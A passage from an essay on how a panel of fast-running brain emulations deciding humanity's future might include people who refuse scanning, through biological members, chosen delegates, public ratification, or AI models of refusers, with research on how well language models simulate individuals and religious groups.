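If emulations ran a thousand times faster than biological people, a biological member's hour-long explanation of why the body matters would take six weeks of the emulations' time. The emulations would probably stop listening, or settle the question before the member had finished.

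The emulations could run at natural speed whenever they met the biological members and speed up afterwards. Suppose the whole panel meets for eight hours a day, and each night the emulations run a thousand times faster for just under nine hours, which gives them a year to think. After a thousand such days, they will have deliberated for a thousand years. On a five-day week, that would take just under four calendar years, compared with one year for a panel of emulations alone. Three extra years is a short delay for a project meant to settle humanity's long-term future.

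This timetable would keep the two groups in contact, but it wouldn't make them equals. Every morning the biological members would face emulated colleagues who had been arguing for another year. They could hear only a summary written by the emulations, and they would never have time to check it. Part-time politicians have a similar difficulty with full-time officials, though officials don't have a year to work between daily meetings.

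The organisers could reduce the gap by slowing the emulations down for the subjects that refusers care about most. The emulations could work at high speed on questions that calculation or evidence can settle, then run at human speed to discuss death, the body or the rights of digital minds with biological members in the room. The drawback is that the emulations would have no more time for those discussions than humans do. As a compromise, they could work out arguments on these subjects at high speed but reach conclusions only in joint sessions.

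Biological members are also cheap. Paying a thousand people €100,000 a year for four years would cost €400 million, a small fraction of the tens of billions that mapping one more brain might cost. A biological group could therefore be large enough to include rare combinations of traits, such as devout people who distrust institutions and whose families would object to a scan. Quotas on attitudes would work far better in this group, since someone who thinks scanning is murder could accept a seat.

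Four years of daily meetings would cause a new skew, because parents of small children, carers and people with good jobs would often decline. Members could serve for a month at a time, but each newcomer would have to catch up on centuries of argument, and the panel would go through about 22 more years of it during their month.

Biological members would also balance the emulations' personal stake in concluding that software matters morally. Biological people have the opposite interest, since they might lose power or resources to digital people. If the group included both, at least neither interest would go unchallenged.

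Some refusers would turn down this offer too. Someone who believes that no small group should settle humanity's values would be supporting such a group by joining it, much as the absolutists thought that farm work helped the war.

### Delegates chosen by the people who refuse

A community whose members refuse to be scanned could choose someone willing to be scanned as its delegate to the panel. The delegate would run as fast as everyone else and could answer new arguments immediately. This is much better than filling a quota from the pool, because the community would pick someone it trusted to explain its position.

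Whether choosing a delegate to be scanned respects the refusal depends on what people object to. Buddhists who leave the dead undisturbed for hours might happily choose a Buddhist from a tradition without that custom. A community that thinks nobody should undergo a fatal scan would be asking its delegate to do something gravely wrong, unless the scan took place after a natural death or did no harm. A community that believes no human mind should become software couldn't send a delegate even under those conditions.

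Communities would also have to agree on who chooses their delegate. Catholics have bishops, but Hindus have no equivalent, and leaders tend to be older and male. A delegate chosen by bishops might represent official teaching better than the views of ordinary believers. In Ghana and Nigeria, many people refused brain donation because they wanted to return to God complete, whatever their scholars taught. The organisers could instead ask refusers to vote for a delegate, which would also include people who refused for non-religious reasons and have no leaders.

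The hardest part is keeping the delegate loyal. In a 2009 article on political representation, Mansbridge says voters can either choose someone who already wants what they want, or watch a representative closely and threaten to remove them. Close watching would hardly work at a thousandfold speed-up, because a delegate who reported to the community every Sunday would live through 19 years between reports. The community would have to depend almost entirely on its original choice, and nobody knows how much a person's convictions would change over a thousand years among people who mostly disagree with them.

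Emulation offers an unusual safeguard, because the organisers could keep a file of the delegate as they were on the first day. If the delegate later abandoned the community's position, a fresh copy could study the argument that had changed the delegate's mind and say whether it was convincing. If many copies were convinced by reading the argument alone, the community would have some reason to take it seriously. If only the delegate who had spent centuries on the panel was convinced, social pressure would be a more likely explanation. But each copy would be another person to care for, so people who worry about the rights of emulations might reject the safeguard.

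Delegates could also stay biological and have a right to be consulted instead of a vote. The Arctic Council, through which eight countries cooperate on Arctic affairs, makes six Indigenous organisations permanent participants. The governments have to consult them fully, but only the governments make the final decision. This arrangement would suit a community that wanted to voice its objections without sharing responsibility for the result, although the panel would be free to ignore those objections.

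### Ratification and veto

The unscanned public could also have the final vote on the panel's proposals, and nothing irreversible would happen until they had approved it. Refusers could take part without being scanned or giving up years of their lives, and someone who thought the panel should never have existed could vote against its proposals.

A public vote would correct some of a skewed panel's errors. In the earlier example, 43% of people worldwide thought that digital minds should have the same rights as biological ones, but refusal raised the figure to 55% on the panel. If the panel proposed equal rights and nobody changed their mind, the public would reject the proposal by 57% to 43%.

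However, a simple majority protects only large groups. If 5% of people hold a worldview and all of them oppose a proposal that 60% of everyone else supports, the proposal would still pass with 57%. The organisers could require more than a simple majority. Australia, for example, changes its constitution only with the approval of a majority of voters nationally and in most of the states. Australians have approved only eight of the 45 changes put to them. A similar rule for the world would protect minorities, but it would also block many good proposals, and leaving things as they are can be harmful too.

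Giving every group a veto would go further still, since any one of them could stop the project. A power to delay is easier to defend. Britain's House of Lords can hold up most bills for about a year but can't block them for good. If a community could delay a proposal about minds or bodies for a year, it would do the world little harm and give the panel a thousand years of its own time to answer the objection.

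The bigger worry about ratification is whether the public could judge the proposals. Voters would have a few months to consider conclusions that took centuries to reach, and emulations with that much time to prepare might be extremely persuasive. In Oregon, a small random group of citizens has sometimes studied a ballot measure for several days and written a page of findings and arguments on both sides, which the state sends to every voter. A biological panel that included many refusers could do this for each of the emulations' proposals. The panel would be slower and less well informed than the emulations, but voters would hear from people who hadn't staked their lives on emulation.

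Ratification also comes late, so the public can reject an answer but can't easily tell if the panel failed to ask a question. If no one on the panel believed that the body has value in itself, they might never consider a future designed around bodies, and the public would never get to vote on one. A vote therefore works better alongside biological members or delegates than as a substitute for them.

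### AI models of people who refuse

Without a scan, an AI model could still speak for a refuser at the emulations' speed. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models to represent individual members of a group looking for statements its members could agree on, and concluded that the approach was feasible. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews a user about their views and then deliberates in their absence. The user can inspect what it said and correct it at any time.

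On a fast panel, even an hour spent checking the agent's work would take six weeks of the emulations' time, so the agent would have to be right most of the time without help. The best evidence on this is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The researchers then had the model predict each person's answers to a standard social survey.

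| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| A two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With the interview and other answers, the model closed about two-thirds of the accuracy gap between predicting someone's answers from their demographics and asking them again. The interview may not need to last two hours. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

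The second row of the table matters more for people who refuse everything. If someone won't give an interview, the organisers would know little more than their age, sex and region, and a model given such details did hardly better than giving everyone the same answer. Everyone in the study had also agreed to a long conversation with an AI, so nobody knows how well the method would work for people who would have refused, and the organisers couldn't easily find out.

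Other research is less encouraging, even about people who cooperate. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested models' predictions of people's answers in four datasets. In all four, the average of other people's answers to the same question was more accurate than the models' predictions. The paper also examined how a person's answer to a particular question differs from what most people say, after allowing for any general tendency to answer high or low. Where people had answered the same questions twice, which made it possible to separate stable opinions from noise, the model recovered only about a tenth of this difference, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

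The two studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Ahn and colleagues used mostly older models, such as GPT-4.1, and no long interviews. On questions about which policies people supported, their models picked up roughly a quarter of what was distinctive about a person's answers, compared with almost nothing on other questions. It's reasonable to expect results to keep improving with newer models and richer information.

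Drifting towards the average would be especially harmful in an emulated panel, though, because the panel would already have plenty of people with common views and would need the model to represent unusual ones. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that models asked to imitate individuals often stay close to how people in general answer, so a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured anyone in particular. A model of a firm refuser could agree with her on nine questions out of ten and still be wrong about the one over which she refused.

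### How well models represent religious groups

The organisers might settle for a model of a worldview instead of a person, but language models have had particular trouble with religion. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models could predict how groups of people answer questions. A score of 100 meant a perfect match, and 0 meant no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular. The best model, from early 2025, scored 40.8. When the researchers asked leading models about a specific group instead of the whole population, accuracy fell most for groups defined by how religious they were. It fell by 9.9 points for those groups, compared with 1.2 for groups defined by gender. The researchers chose questions on which groups disagreed strongly, so the drop would probably be smaller on a typical question.

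Newer models are better at this kind of task but still make many mistakes. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested whether models could identify the direction in which one group's opinions differ from another's. Claude Opus 5 was right 82.9% of the time, Opus 5.5 80.9%, and a specialised model small enough to run on a laptop 84.3%. A simple statistical model based on demographics was right 76.8% of the time. Getting the direction wrong almost one time in five would be tolerable in market research, but alarming if the model were a religion's only representative.

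Richer information about individuals doesn't seem to remove the problem with religion. Park and colleagues checked whether their method was less accurate for some groups than others. Adding interviews and survey answers narrowed the accuracy gaps by education, income and political ideology. Only the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew, from 2.7 points to 3.9. The increase is small, but a tool meant to represent devout people should narrow that gap.

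Models also have leanings. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found that they seldom mention religion when they answer everyday ethical questions. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) measured how far 20 models supported people who were thinking of joining or leaving a religion. Nearly all the models discouraged joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged leaving. They were neutral towards Buddhism on average, but only because some strongly favoured it and others strongly disfavoured it. A model can presumably argue for a religion that it would advise people to leave, but the organisers would need members of each religion to check how well it did so. Switching to another company's model might also produce a very different portrayal of a Buddhist.

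*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) warns that simulated respondents may flatten a group or turn it into a caricature. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that models given only people's demographics understated how much opinions vary and overstated how closely they follow political ideology. Adding both interviews and survey answers removed a little more than half of each error. A panel could therefore include a simulated Muslim who agrees with every conservative position, which would make real Muslims' objections easier to dismiss.

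### Whether simulating a refuser repeats the wrong

If the models become good enough, the organisers will have to ask whether they may simulate someone who has already refused to be copied.

People who refused because the scan would kill them or cut up their brain might gladly send an AI model built from an interview instead. But if someone refused because they didn't want strangers searching their mind, building a model from their messages and medical records would also invade their privacy. Bonagiri and colleagues call a model built without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent a "shadow twin". The data for one often already exists, so refusing a scan wouldn't stop someone from building it.

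Tech Policy Press describes a similar case discussed by the philosopher Paula Sweeney. John makes a chatbot of his former partner, Abigail, without asking her, to continue their relationship. Sweeney argues that this is intuitively a form of harassment, because Abigail wanted the relationship to end. Someone who had turned down the panel could make a similar complaint if the organisers consulted a copy of her anyway.

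But people imagine what others would say all the time, and a panel should be free to ask how a devout Catholic might respond to an argument. The authority given to the answer matters most. If a model produces an objection that the panel hadn't considered, the panel can judge it on its merits. If the model's output is a yes, and the organisers record it as the consent of a person or a community, they have replaced people who refused with a model that produces agreement. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that simulations should supplement participation, not replace it. Hu and colleagues similarly warn that a simulation can take away marginalised groups' chance to shape decisions that affect them.

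The organisers could therefore let AI models raise objections but never vote or consent on anyone's behalf. They could build general models of worldviews from published texts, ask believers to correct them, and model an individual only if that person agreed. The invitation could ask separately about a scan, a seat as a biological member, an interview for an AI model, and a vote on the results. Someone could then refuse the scan and accept everything else, and the organisers wouldn't have to guess what the refusal meant.

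Better technology would make permission more important. To represent a refuser in a debate lasting centuries, a model would need to predict how she would respond to arguments that nobody has made yet, and how those arguments would change her over time. A model that could do that reliably would be very close to an emulation, even though nobody had scanned her brain. If she had refused the scan because she didn't want a copy of her mind to exist, the same objection would apply to the model.
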